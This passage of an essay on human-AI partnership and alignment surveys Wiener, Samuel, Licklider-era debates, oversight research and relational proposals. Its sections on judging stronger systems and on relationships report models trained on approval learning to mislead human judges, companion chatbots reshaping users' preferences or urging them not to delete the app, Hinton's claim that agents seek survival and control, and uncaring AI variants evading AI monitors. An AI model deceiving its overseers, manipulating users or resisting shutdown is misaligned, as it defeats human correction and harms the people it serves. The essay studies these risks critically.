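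Wiener points out that a machine can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, often through speed and precision alone. People may be able to work out how it reached its result, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compares them to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. People may have all the power they need over a machine and still lack the information to use it in time. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

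One of Wiener's examples doesn't depend on great speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's other example is nuclear war. A machine built to decide when to launch couldn't learn from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The time available for noticing such a mistake was shrinking. The historian Sungook Hong points out in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that a president who had sent bombers would have had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return, whereas the order to launch missiles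 took a few minutes and nobody could reverse it. Hong also describes a case that went better, in which John Glenn insisted on steering his spacecraft himself when its automatic controls began to malfunction. He could do so because he knew about the fault and still had time to act.

Wiener then draws two general lessons. The first is that slave owners want a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". A clever Greek slave must often have ruled his duller Roman master. The second is that we should expect trouble whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together and one has not fully conveyed the purpose to the other. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If people cannot interfere with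 a machine once it has started, Wiener writes, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

People who work on alignment often cite that last sentence as an early statement of their problem. It is also about partnership, since man and machine in Wiener's essay share what he calls a joint enterprise, which fails because they differ too much in speed and understanding to correct each other. He thought the same trouble could arise when the person is the faster partner, as when a scientist contributes to science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life. The scientist can judge only very partially whether that process serves the human ends he cares about.

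### Samuel's reply

The checkers program Wiener had in mind was almost certainly Arthur Samuel's. Burck's Fortune article includes a photograph of Samuel playing against it on an IBM 7090 in 1959. Samuel replied to Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that any intention it seems to have is either one the programmer specified in advance or a "subsidiary" one that the machine derives from those intentions by following the programmer's rules. He accepted that programs might change their own rules, and even that one machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

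The press took an interest in the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over. It also quotes Samuel's reply to Wiener: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Wiener had rejected this opinion at the start of his essay. Good's point that a learning machine can gain abilities its instructor never had applies to Samuel's own program, which could beat him. Samuel was right in the sense that everything the program did followed from what he had written, but that doesn't mean he foresaw what it would do or would have approved of it.

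Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions describes Wiener's danger well. The bottle factory has no will. Its aim of making more bottles follows from the owner's instruction to produce as many as possible, by rules the owner accepted, and the result ruins him. The genies and talismans in Wiener's essay are dangerous for the same reason, since they grant exactly what somebody asked for. Samuel's reply to Butler, who had imagined machines taking over, mostly doesn't address the worry about machines that obey too literally.

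He does have a good objection to the passage on slavery. An enslaved philosopher had interests of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener does not explain how a checkers program would acquire any. Intelligence alone does not give it a motive to disobey. The comparison works better without that motive. Suppose the slave is perfectly loyal, but his master can't tell good advice from bad. The master will still end up doing whatever the slave recommends, and his authority will depend on the slave's honesty and good sense.

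Samuel's either-or is also less secure than he thought. People's wills are shaped by evolution and upbringing, and most people don't conclude that this makes them illusory. A machine might likewise acquire something like purposes through training, without magic. Modern AI developers write the training procedure and choose the examples, but they don't write rules that set the model's aims, and they often discover its tendencies only by testing it. One can still say that everything in the model came from people, but only in the sense that everything in a pupil came from teachers and books, and this gives little assurance about the model's aims.

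Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that many problems which then seemed to need human intelligence should rightly go to machines. In later comments, published in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late concern with automation almost paranoid and his fears largely unjustified. The paper he was commenting on dates from 1952, when Wiener was much calmer and thought that machines posed no danger from an independent will and would merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel explains that this calm depended partly on Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and he lists the advances that had proved the belief wrong, including chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. Samuel could reject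 that belief and remain unworried because his own reassurance had always rested on machines' lack of a will rather than on limits to what they could do.

### Danger within the interim, and a level that keeps rising

Wiener's argument applies to the period of symbiosis that Licklider looked forward to. In Licklider's example, a commander loses his battle because the computer answers too late. A faster computer would save him, but Wiener asks whether he could examine its answer before acting on it. The two concerns are compatible, but speeding up the computer to solve Licklider's problem makes Wiener's worse. On Wiener's account, people could lose effective control while they were still the more intelligent partner, decades before any machine could outgrow them. Those who expect a long interim therefore can't assume it will be a safe time to prepare.

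Wiener also left open whether people would stay ahead. He sorted decisions by level, from the choice of a move, to the choice of a strategy, to the considerations behind the strategy, to the judgement of how much past experience is still relevant. Engineers had built good machines for the lowest level and were beginning to build them for the next, and he saw no specific limit to how high the machines might go. He wrote that "for a long time at least" there would always be some level at which the brain was better, though this level might "shift upwards and upwards". Licklider made a similar qualification when he said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

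As machines have become more capable, people have also tended to claim higher abilities as distinctively human. Hong finds that writers in the 1960s, faced with machines that seemed to think, came to regard emotions and feelings, rather than intelligence, as essentially human. Setting goals looks like the highest ability, and so the last that people would have to give up.

But setting goals may not be a level in Wiener's sense. A machine could become better than any official at working out what would make a city healthier. But deciding whether to spend the city's money on health or on parks is partly a matter of whose wishes count, and people don't lose the right to decide about their own lives because an adviser is cleverer. A client who knows nothing about engineering still decides whether to build the house. I think this is the best defence of the position, since it doesn't require people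 to be better than machines at anything, only that the client can find out whether the builder has done what was asked.

Wiener also thought that much depended on effort. He told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", because people who worshipped gadgets didn't bother to learn what they could and could not leave to machines.

### AI as normal technology

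The most influential modern version of the view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, and as a tool that people can and should control. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than how human and machine intelligence compare. People have always gained power through technology, which has made modern humans "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, although human biology has hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

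This is true almost by definition, because someone who simply passes on an AI system's answer performs as well as the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person teamed with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. Much of their case therefore depends on how many tasks resemble chess. They think few do, because high-speed calculation brings little advantage in most areas, and because part of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

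Narayanan and Kapoor then describe how people would keep control. They doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because the person either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. Instead, they recommend methods from engineering and computer security. Auditors would test systems before and during use, monitors would call in a person when something looked wrong, and circuit breakers would stop a system that crossed a safety limit. Developers would give each system access only to what it needed and make its actions reversible where they could. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control and of specifying what AI should do. They point out that much of the effort in outsourcing software goes into saying exactly what one wants. Factory work changed in a similar way, from manual labour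 to watching and adjusting machines.

These proposals answer Wiener better than Samuel did. A circuit breaker works even if nobody understands the machine's reasoning, and a reversible action leaves time for criticism. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which supplied Wiener's gravest example. They also expect market forces to do most to keep AI under control, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the companies with weaker safety records fell behind Waymo. Companies lose business over failures that customers or regulators notice, and crashes are hard to miss. It's much less clear that a company would lose business over an AI adviser whose bad advice nobody could recognise as bad.

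*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because slow adoption gives people time to establish control but can't show that they will be able to control more capable systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not rest their case for safety on slow adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they wrote that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

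In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is right "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They favour a broad set of defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one.

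The original essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor write "We do not know" about what comes after it, so they do not claim that people will always be in control. Like Licklider, they describe a long period in which people and machines work together with people in charge, and decline to plan beyond it, though Licklider named what he expected next. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and politicians have begun to make the same demand without a time limit. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

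### Judging work one could not do

A demand of this kind means little if people can't tell whether a machine has done what they wanted. Sometimes they can tell easily, even when the machine is far more capable than they are. Samuel knew when he had lost to his checkers program. Software can check a formal proof no matter who or what found it, so mathematicians can rely on some AI proofs that few of them could have produced. Judging the result is harder when checking takes nearly as much ability as doing the work, or when the result appears too late to change course.

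In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried to imitate the problem with models in place of people. They trained a strong model on answers supplied by a weak one, errors included, and measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovered. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, for example, and the strong model would score 90 with correct training answers, then a score of 84 recovers four-fifths of the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap with an extra term in training that rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to conveying a human purpose, ordinary training on the weak model's answers recovered only about 10 per cent. The experiment is now mainly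 of historical interest. It shows that a strong model can make good use of poor instruction, but not that the instructor can tell whether this has happened.

Debate tries to help the judge directly by having two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, in the hope that it is easier to expose a falsehood than to defend one. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories that only the debaters had been allowed to read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without one. This is a large effect, but the judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Quotations may not help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

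Later work suggests the benefit is real but uneven. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) had people with differing prior beliefs assess claims about COVID-19 with the help of either two opposed AI advisers or a single one. Debate improved their accuracy by up to 10 per cent over the single adviser. It helped people with mainstream beliefs considerably more than sceptics, so the quality of the final judgement still depended partly on the judge's prior beliefs.

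Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability widens. They used four games and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side would be expected to score ten times as much as the weaker, the overseer succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, but only 10 per cent of the time when it had to find a flaw that the stronger model had deliberately hidden in a program. The rates fell further as the gap grew. Games between models are a rough substitute for human institutions, and nobody need rely on a single overseer. Still, the results suggest that the ability to judge a stronger model declines as the gap widens, at a rate that depends heavily on the task.

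There is also evidence that ordinary training can make judging harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to check a model's answers. After the usual training on human approval, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told it to deceive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on reading questions and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. This comes close to what Wiener feared. The designers wanted correct answers but trained the model to give answers that people approve of, and the judges had too little time to notice the difference.

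The way AI has developed gives this view some support at present. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified results, where it has improved rapidly, and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. So machines have advanced most where people can most easily check them, and experts can still recognise poor work in at least some areas where checking takes judgement. But these reviewers were better researchers than the agents, so their verdict doesn't show how well they would judge an agent better than themselves.

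An experiment that could settle the matter would need such agents, rewarded in training for winning approval whether or not they were right. People, using any weaker AI tools they liked, would judge work that they could not have produced themselves. The questions would be ones whose answers the experimenters could later learn independently, such as whether a forecast came true or a trial failed. The experimenters would then repeat the test with the same judges, stronger agents and shorter deadlines. If the judges' accuracy held steady as the gap widened, people could keep the final say over machines that had outgrown them in every other respect. If it fell towards chance, people might still announce the goals, but the machines would in effect decide what counted as reaching them. Goals such as a fair law or a good education have no later answer to check the verdict against, so the best anyone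 could do is see whether people still stood by their judgement after years of living with the result.

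## Proposals to align AI through a lasting relationship

Engelbart's architect, Samuel's programmer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's auditors all state a purpose and then check whether the machine has served it. Researchers who propose relational alignment rely less on instructing and checking the machine, and more on people and machines continuing to adjust to each other. They differ on how long they expect the relationship to last and what they expect to sustain it.

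Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers, most from 2019 onwards, and found that researchers often treated alignment as a fixed task of making AI match people. In their version of bidirectional alignment, people would also learn to understand, criticise and work with AI, and would change some of their habits. One reason is that people's preferences shift as they use AI, so a system that suits them now may not suit them later, even if it hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues call alignment an "ongoing, mutual process" and give it no end date. A call for a 2026 workshop on the same idea, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), asks for "strategies to maintain alignment" while people and AI adapt to each other.

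Other proposals differ widely in how long a relationship they have in mind. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, consider the months or years that one person spends with one assistant or companion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, ask which rules of human relationships should apply to AI tutors, carers and friends, but only for current systems and their near successors. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, expect generations of people to work out shared principles with superintelligent AI, which Good called the ultraintelligent machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants such machines to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, and apparently means this to be permanent.

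| Proposal | What people contribute | What changes on each side | What happens if machines become better than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Values, feedback and criticism | Developers fit AI to people; people learn to work with AI and question it | Supervision gets harder, which they list as a challenge |
| Kirk and colleagues | Goals and feedback | AI adapts to one user, whose preferences and judgement shift in turn | They don't say |
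| Earp and colleagues | Norms taken from human relationships | Designers fit AI to its role; people's expectations change with experience | Outside their scope, though they expect norms to evolve |
| Zeng and colleagues | Early teaching, then a share in writing common values | AI gains empathy and a sense of self; people revise their values | Both sides shape the values, with no guarantee of harmony |
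| Hinton | Their need for care | Developers instil a maternal instinct; people stop acting as the boss | The machines go on caring |

The model of human relationships that Earp and colleagues use helps to explain which of these proposals Licklider's caveat threatens. In a transaction, each side gives because it expects a comparable return, and both keep track of who owes what. In a relationship of care, one side gives because the other needs something. A restaurant owner may turn away a hungry person who can't pay, but it would be terrible for a parent to do the same to a child. Licklider predicted in his caveat that people will stop contributing to the main intellectual advances. That threatens a relationship to the extent that it is a transaction, but hardly affects care. Proposals that treat people as the source of values fall somewhere between, because a person who has nothing to add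 to the work may still decide its purpose.

### Relationships that rest on useful work

*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes "symbiotic cognition", in which a person and an AI acquire knowledge as a single unit, constrain each other and do "complementary cognitive labor", which is close to Licklider's division of labour. Safety then means keeping two unlike thinkers in stable coordination, without one dominating or replacing the other. The paper cites studies in which such designs did better than full automation, but adds that this depends on how much the person and AI complement each other in the task. If a machine does every part of a task better, the studies no longer give a reason to keep the person.

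*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) extends the idea to whole societies and calls the result "conditional mutualism under governance". People and AI each supply something the other needs, while institutions keep the exchange contestable and reversible. In the theory's dynamical model, reciprocity strengthens coexistence and unlimited coupling endangers it. The mutualism depends on machines needing what people supply. Institutions can insist on fair terms for that supply, but they can't create the need. If people had less to offer that machines needed, governance would have to replace reciprocity, and the proposal would become one for controlling AI.

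Both proposals could serve well for as long as people remain useful, which may be a long time. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and suggests that people could remain interesting to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, through their creativity, empathy, ethics, culture and uniqueness. They could also create things that AGI "cannot generate internally", which would give it a reason to cooperate. The paper recommends that, in the meantime, people explain to AI why their goals matter to them and cooperate more with one another so that AI has better examples to learn from.

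A machine that had outgrown people would presumably match them in most of these abilities, including creativity. It could not match their uniqueness, but that has value only to a machine that already cares about it, just as a grandmother's letters matter mainly to her family. An AGI that valued people for their uniqueness would be closer to caring about them than to trading with them. Interest alone is also poor protection. People have put chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories because they find them fascinating.

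### People as the source of values

People who give a machine its purpose, as a client does for a builder, don't have to impress it. Whether this role would last depends partly on what the machine aims at. Shen and colleagues compare six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, informed desires, interests and values. A machine that followed instructions would always need someone to give them, but one that served people's interests, meaning what is objectively best for them, could in principle work these out and act without asking, as a vet does with a dog. Shen and colleagues choose values, which they define as what people morally ought to do according to individuals or society, so people have a part however capable the machine becomes.

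There is also reason to think people would not run out of values to supply. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that people generate values through the practices in which things come to matter to them, rather than holding values that already exist and only need to be extracted and encoded. On this view, a machine that knew everything about people's values in 2026 would still have to stay in touch with people to learn their values in 2036.

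A capable enough machine might predict them instead of asking people. Zeng and colleagues already look to algorithms that track and forecast moral progress. If the forecasts were good, the machine would no longer need information from people. It might still ask them, but only if it thought their agreement mattered in itself, as a doctor asks for consent even when the patient's answer is obvious. The caveat gives no reason to expect a machine to lose this respect for people's agreement. But developers would have to build it in, because greater ability gives a machine no reason to acquire it.

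The caveat becomes a serious problem if people can no longer convey their values or revise them for themselves. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that values are difficult to convey, since checking each step of a complex task can be slow or infeasible for people. The experiments on weak overseers described earlier also suggest this difficulty. Kirk and colleagues are more concerned with revision. Researchers have usually assumed that what a person wants is stable and settled before the person starts using the AI. The AI learns those wants as a reward function, and the person's ratings supply the reward signal, which measures how well the AI is doing. In a close relationship, the AI influences both what the person wants and how they rate it.

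Suppose someone wants to see more of her friends and gives her AI companion low ratings whenever it keeps her at home. The companion could raise its ratings by encouraging her to go out, or by becoming such good company that after a year she no longer misses her friends. The ratings improve equally in both cases, and in the second she may honestly say that she has what she wants. Kirk and colleagues define "social reward hacking" as an AI's use of social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as high ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. They cite flattery that arises from training on user approval, and Replika chatbots that have urged users not to delete the app.

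The same attachment can weaken the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. An off switch is less useful if people can't bear to use it. Kirk and colleagues cite users who grieved when a companion service closed. They propose judging an AI by whether it supports its users' basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and close ties with others over time. An assistant might sometimes withhold help so that its user keeps a skill. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly treats the relationship as the unit of ethics, on the grounds that the obligations in a relationship are not preferences. For example, someone may owe a friend the truth even if the friend would rate it badly.

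Kirk and colleagues expect "deeper, more persistent relationships" with AI, but they don't say what would happen to these relationships once AI surpassed people. Their argument implies that the relationships would become more dangerous, because an AI that was a better judge of people would be better at changing them. For now, a company usually decides how long the relationship lasts. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as layered, because the provider behind the system can alter it or turn it off. They compare the provider to parents who employ a nanny. Caring parents who had to let the nanny go would prepare the child for it, whereas a provider has no such concern of its own for the user. Many of these relationships may therefore end because a company changed its product, long before any machine outgrows its user.

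Zeng and colleagues do address machines far more capable than people. They see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence should or would stay with conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They therefore argue that people should revise their own values too, and that the two sides should write the principles of a "sustainable symbiotic society" together. They don't promise that this society would last. They write that there would be "no guarantee that AGI and Superintelligence will live in harmony with human", and good reasons for it only if both sides succeed in agreeing on values.

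Zeng and colleagues also want oversight to rest on an ultimate human decision, which fits awkwardly with joint authorship of values. If people can overrule the machines on any principle, the machines are only advisers. If they can't, the human share in the values depends on how much weight the machines give it, and a much more persuasive co-author could reduce that share to nothing even as people approved every draft. Zeng and colleagues seem to see this risk, because they also want the machines to have empathy. Their proposal therefore relies on care as well as shared values.

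### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, starts from something like Licklider's caveat, as he expects AI to surpass people. According to Fortune, he thinks the idea of people controlling the technology will then no longer be relevant. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI agents would quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* repeats his prediction that most such AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want people to die.

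Hinton has since said that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he showed a slide stating that AI should want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential". In this relationship, people contribute very little beyond having needs and making them known, and they have to give up the role of employer. Parents don't keep a baby because it helps them think, so Hinton's plan doesn't depend on people remaining useful for intellectual work.

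Hinton's argument that the instinct would last has some merit. A mother who loved her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, because she could foresee how they would suffer. Any agent that judges changes to itself by its present aims has the same reason to refuse changes that would undermine those aims. But this protects only against changes that the agent foresees and chooses. Further learning might wear the instinct away without the agent choosing to lose it, and Hinton says only that "most" of the mothers would keep it. BetaKit reports that he counts on the caring machines to protect people from the rest.

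EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* relays an October 2026 report that Hinton himself questioned whether the protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code. He also does not think today's AI has such a drive. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that present systems' main concern "is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them.

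Some critics object to the image itself. TechCentral.ie published a criticism of its gender roles. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would partly address it. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* ("Is AI a new entity or a prediction tool?", 2026) reports that cognitive scientists disagree about the proposal. Talk of giving AI instincts may be misplaced if it is only a tool, but developers can try to influence how it treats people without settling what it is, because even a tool can treat people well or badly if it acts on its own for long periods.

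The comparison has a deeper weakness. Natural selection favoured mothers who looked after their young, because the young carried their genes, but selection among AI systems may work against caring for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, agrees with Hinton that the outcome will ultimately depend on how much AI cares about people, but asks what happens when variants of AI compete. A caring variant leaves some resources to people, while an uncaring one keeps them. If variants spread in proportion to what they keep, the uncaring one spreads faster unless its expected penalty is at least as large as the caring variant's gift. For example, if caring variants leave people 10 per cent of their resources and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, each one caught must lose at least a fifth of its resources.

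If the monitors are AI systems too, uncaring variants can spread among them and weaken detection. In Mohseni's model, if monitors initially catch half of the uncaring variants and take two-fifths of the resources of each one they catch, the uncaring variants die out when they make up less than half of the population but take over when they make up more. The model assumes that the variants that keep the most resources succeed. At present, companies decide which models to copy and which to retire, which Mohseni counts as a sanction. Care could therefore last for some time with human help, but Hinton's plan is for a world in which people no longer have that control.

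### Forming the machine's character in time

Those who hope to align AI through care can accept that machines will outgrow the partnership, provided it lasts long enough for people to form the machines' character. Zeng and colleagues say that people should teach current AI as they would a child, and give it empathy and a sense of self while they can still control it. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of humanity's future with that of gorillas today, whose fate depends more on people than on themselves. They reply that people can still shape the machines, whereas gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour.

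Zeng and colleagues describe the upbringing in stages. The AI would first learn to perceive itself and recognise the effects of its actions. It would then learn to distinguish itself from others and infer what they think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Finally, it would come to share their feelings and treat their interests as its own. The researchers admit that a machine could also use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate, so they want outside oversight as well.

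Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and tried out such an upbringing in a small simulated world. A few people become thirsty, and a "child" program can either bring them water before a deadline or carry on with a task of its own that earns it a reward. If the water is poisoned, the child has to replace it before serving anyone. A "mother" program stops the child's harmful choices, trains it to reproduce her judgements, and then leaves.

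Balogh first proves that a program learns exactly the same behaviour whatever counts as harm, if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person. Care therefore has to come from outside such a program's objective, and developers can't expect it to appear as a by-product of skill at other tasks.

Whether the child keeps caring after the mother has gone depends on how care enters its decisions. Suppose care only reduces the value of a harmful action to a fifth. If helping is worth 1 to the child, it will ignore the thirsty person as soon as its own task is worth more than 5, and a larger reduction only raises that threshold. Balogh therefore uses a veto. The child scores every action from 0 to 1 for its effect on the person, including what the action leaves possible later, and may not choose one that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available. When the water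 is poisoned and two steps are left, continuing the task harms nobody yet but scores only 0.2, because it leaves too little time to help safely. The child must then replace the water, however large the reward for its own task.

Balogh also tested whether the veto survives further learning. In a second simulated world, where the child prepares something to say, Balogh trained the network further to make its internal representations of harmless and harmful replies more alike. A protective rule blocked any change that would leave the child unable to tell them apart by a set margin. Networks with this protection completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes across the two worlds.

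These guarantees hold only while the veto and the protective rule are safe from change. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them, and did not test a child that had become more capable than its mother. The experiment therefore does not resolve Hinton's doubt about machines that rewrite their own code. A veto that the child can't remove is also more like a restraint than part of the child's character. The experiment shows that care can survive learning in a simple world, but not that a superior machine would want to keep caring.

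Even a well-brought-up AI may need support afterwards. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) warns that even well-established alignment can erode once people lift restrictions on where AI may operate, and concludes that continuing incentives must sustain it. Companies also replace their models often, so each generation needs its own upbringing, and later ones may get it from other machines. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up another's behavioural trait by training on its outputs, even when these were only number sequences that never mentioned the trait. This happened only when the two models were of the same kind. AI might pass on care in this way, but it might pass on a fault just as easily, and a person reading the training data would not notice either. Forming a machine's character early is probably the best use of the interim,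 but it does not ensure that the machine or its successors will stay aligned.

### Changing the terms as abilities change

Another answer is that people can renegotiate a relationship. Earp and colleagues point out that patients once simply obeyed their doctors, but in recent decades the two have increasingly shared decisions, even though doctors still know more. Earp and colleagues expect at least some norms between people and AI to evolve as the technology advances. On this view, the relationship might outlast Licklider's interim, and people could move from being colleagues to being clients, and later to a role that has no name yet.

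Patients, however, had some power. They could change doctors, sue them or vote for new laws, and doctors still needed their trust. The terms of a relationship between people and much stronger machines would reflect what each side could do at the time. A party that is growing stronger can't easily commit to keeping today's terms. People who want good terms therefore have reason to settle them early, but that is difficult if they are counting on adjusting them later.

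The terms may also change without negotiation. Earp and colleagues imagine an AI teacher that explains well, notices confusion and responds kindly to insecure students. The students may come to feel that they ought to do what it tells them, though it may have no moral claim to that authority. People defer to a system that keeps being right, until there is a hierarchy that no one agreed to. Each deferral may be sensible, yet people may end up giving up more than they would have accepted in a single bargain. Mutual adaptation is a safeguard only if people notice which side is adapting more.

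### Unequal relationships

The last answer is that a relationship doesn't have to be equal to be real or good. Earp and colleagues describe the relationship between a parent and a young child as involving both care and hierarchy. The parent has more authority and therefore more responsibility to provide, teach and lead. Few people would say the child's dependence makes this a lesser relationship than one between business partners. If machines cared about people in the same way, people could lose every intellectual advantage and still be well looked after.

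Care alone would not make it acceptable for an AI to act as a mother to humanity. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* points out that drug cartels care about their operations too. Care becomes ethical only within limits that include accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, which broadly means that nobody lives at another's mercy, however kind. Parents meet these conditions partly because their authority shrinks as the child grows up and because relatives, teachers and courts can step in. An AI mother's authority would not shrink, since people would never catch up with it, and perhaps only other machines would be strong enough to intervene.

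A closer comparison may be an adult with a legal guardian. Courts generally appoint a guardian only for someone who can't manage their own affairs, and that person can usually ask the court to restore their rights. Most people under the care of a superintelligence could still run their own lives, though less well than the machine could, and no court would appoint a guardian for that reason.

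## The view that people and machines would merge

Some writers have expected people and machines to join so closely that machines could not outgrow people, because whatever improved the machine would improve the person too. The physicist J. D. Bernal described such a union in 1929, three decades before Licklider's essay, and Elon Musk has said it is the purpose of his brain-implant company, Neuralink. A merger would answer Licklider's caveat only if it lasted and the closer connection let people keep pace with machines.

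### Bernal, Clarke and the organic part

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal says that people could overcome the body's limits only by replacing its parts with machinery, until perhaps only the brain remained. He then pictures minds that live in small units, communicate across space and sense the world through distant instruments. In the cold and emptiness of space, he writes, these minds would increasingly feel the advantage of "containing no organic material at all", which implies that the brain would eventually be replaced too.

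He expected this to change people. Linked minds would have a weaker sense of self, and he couldn't tell whether they would fuse into one intelligence or form rival groups. He thought people would probably alter their bodies without considering the psychological effects, which might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its powers. Once changed, they would also "desire something new". This is a problem for anyone who hopes that merging would keep machines aligned, because even if the machine served the merged person's wishes perfectly, some of those wishes would have come from the merger. Kirk and colleagues' worry about companions that reshape what their users want would apply even more strongly to a machine inside the user's head.

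Clarke credited Bernal with the idea in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The chapter, "The Obsolescence of Man", began as an article in Playboy in July 1961. Clarke revised the book several times, and Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces the chapter from the 1999 edition. In that version, Clarke expects a brief golden age in which people enjoy the power of their new partners. A person might join temporarily with a machine and so become a spaceship, a submarine or a television network. But Clarke thinks the organic part will eventually become "such a hindrance that it has to be discarded", and he sees nothing to regret in that.

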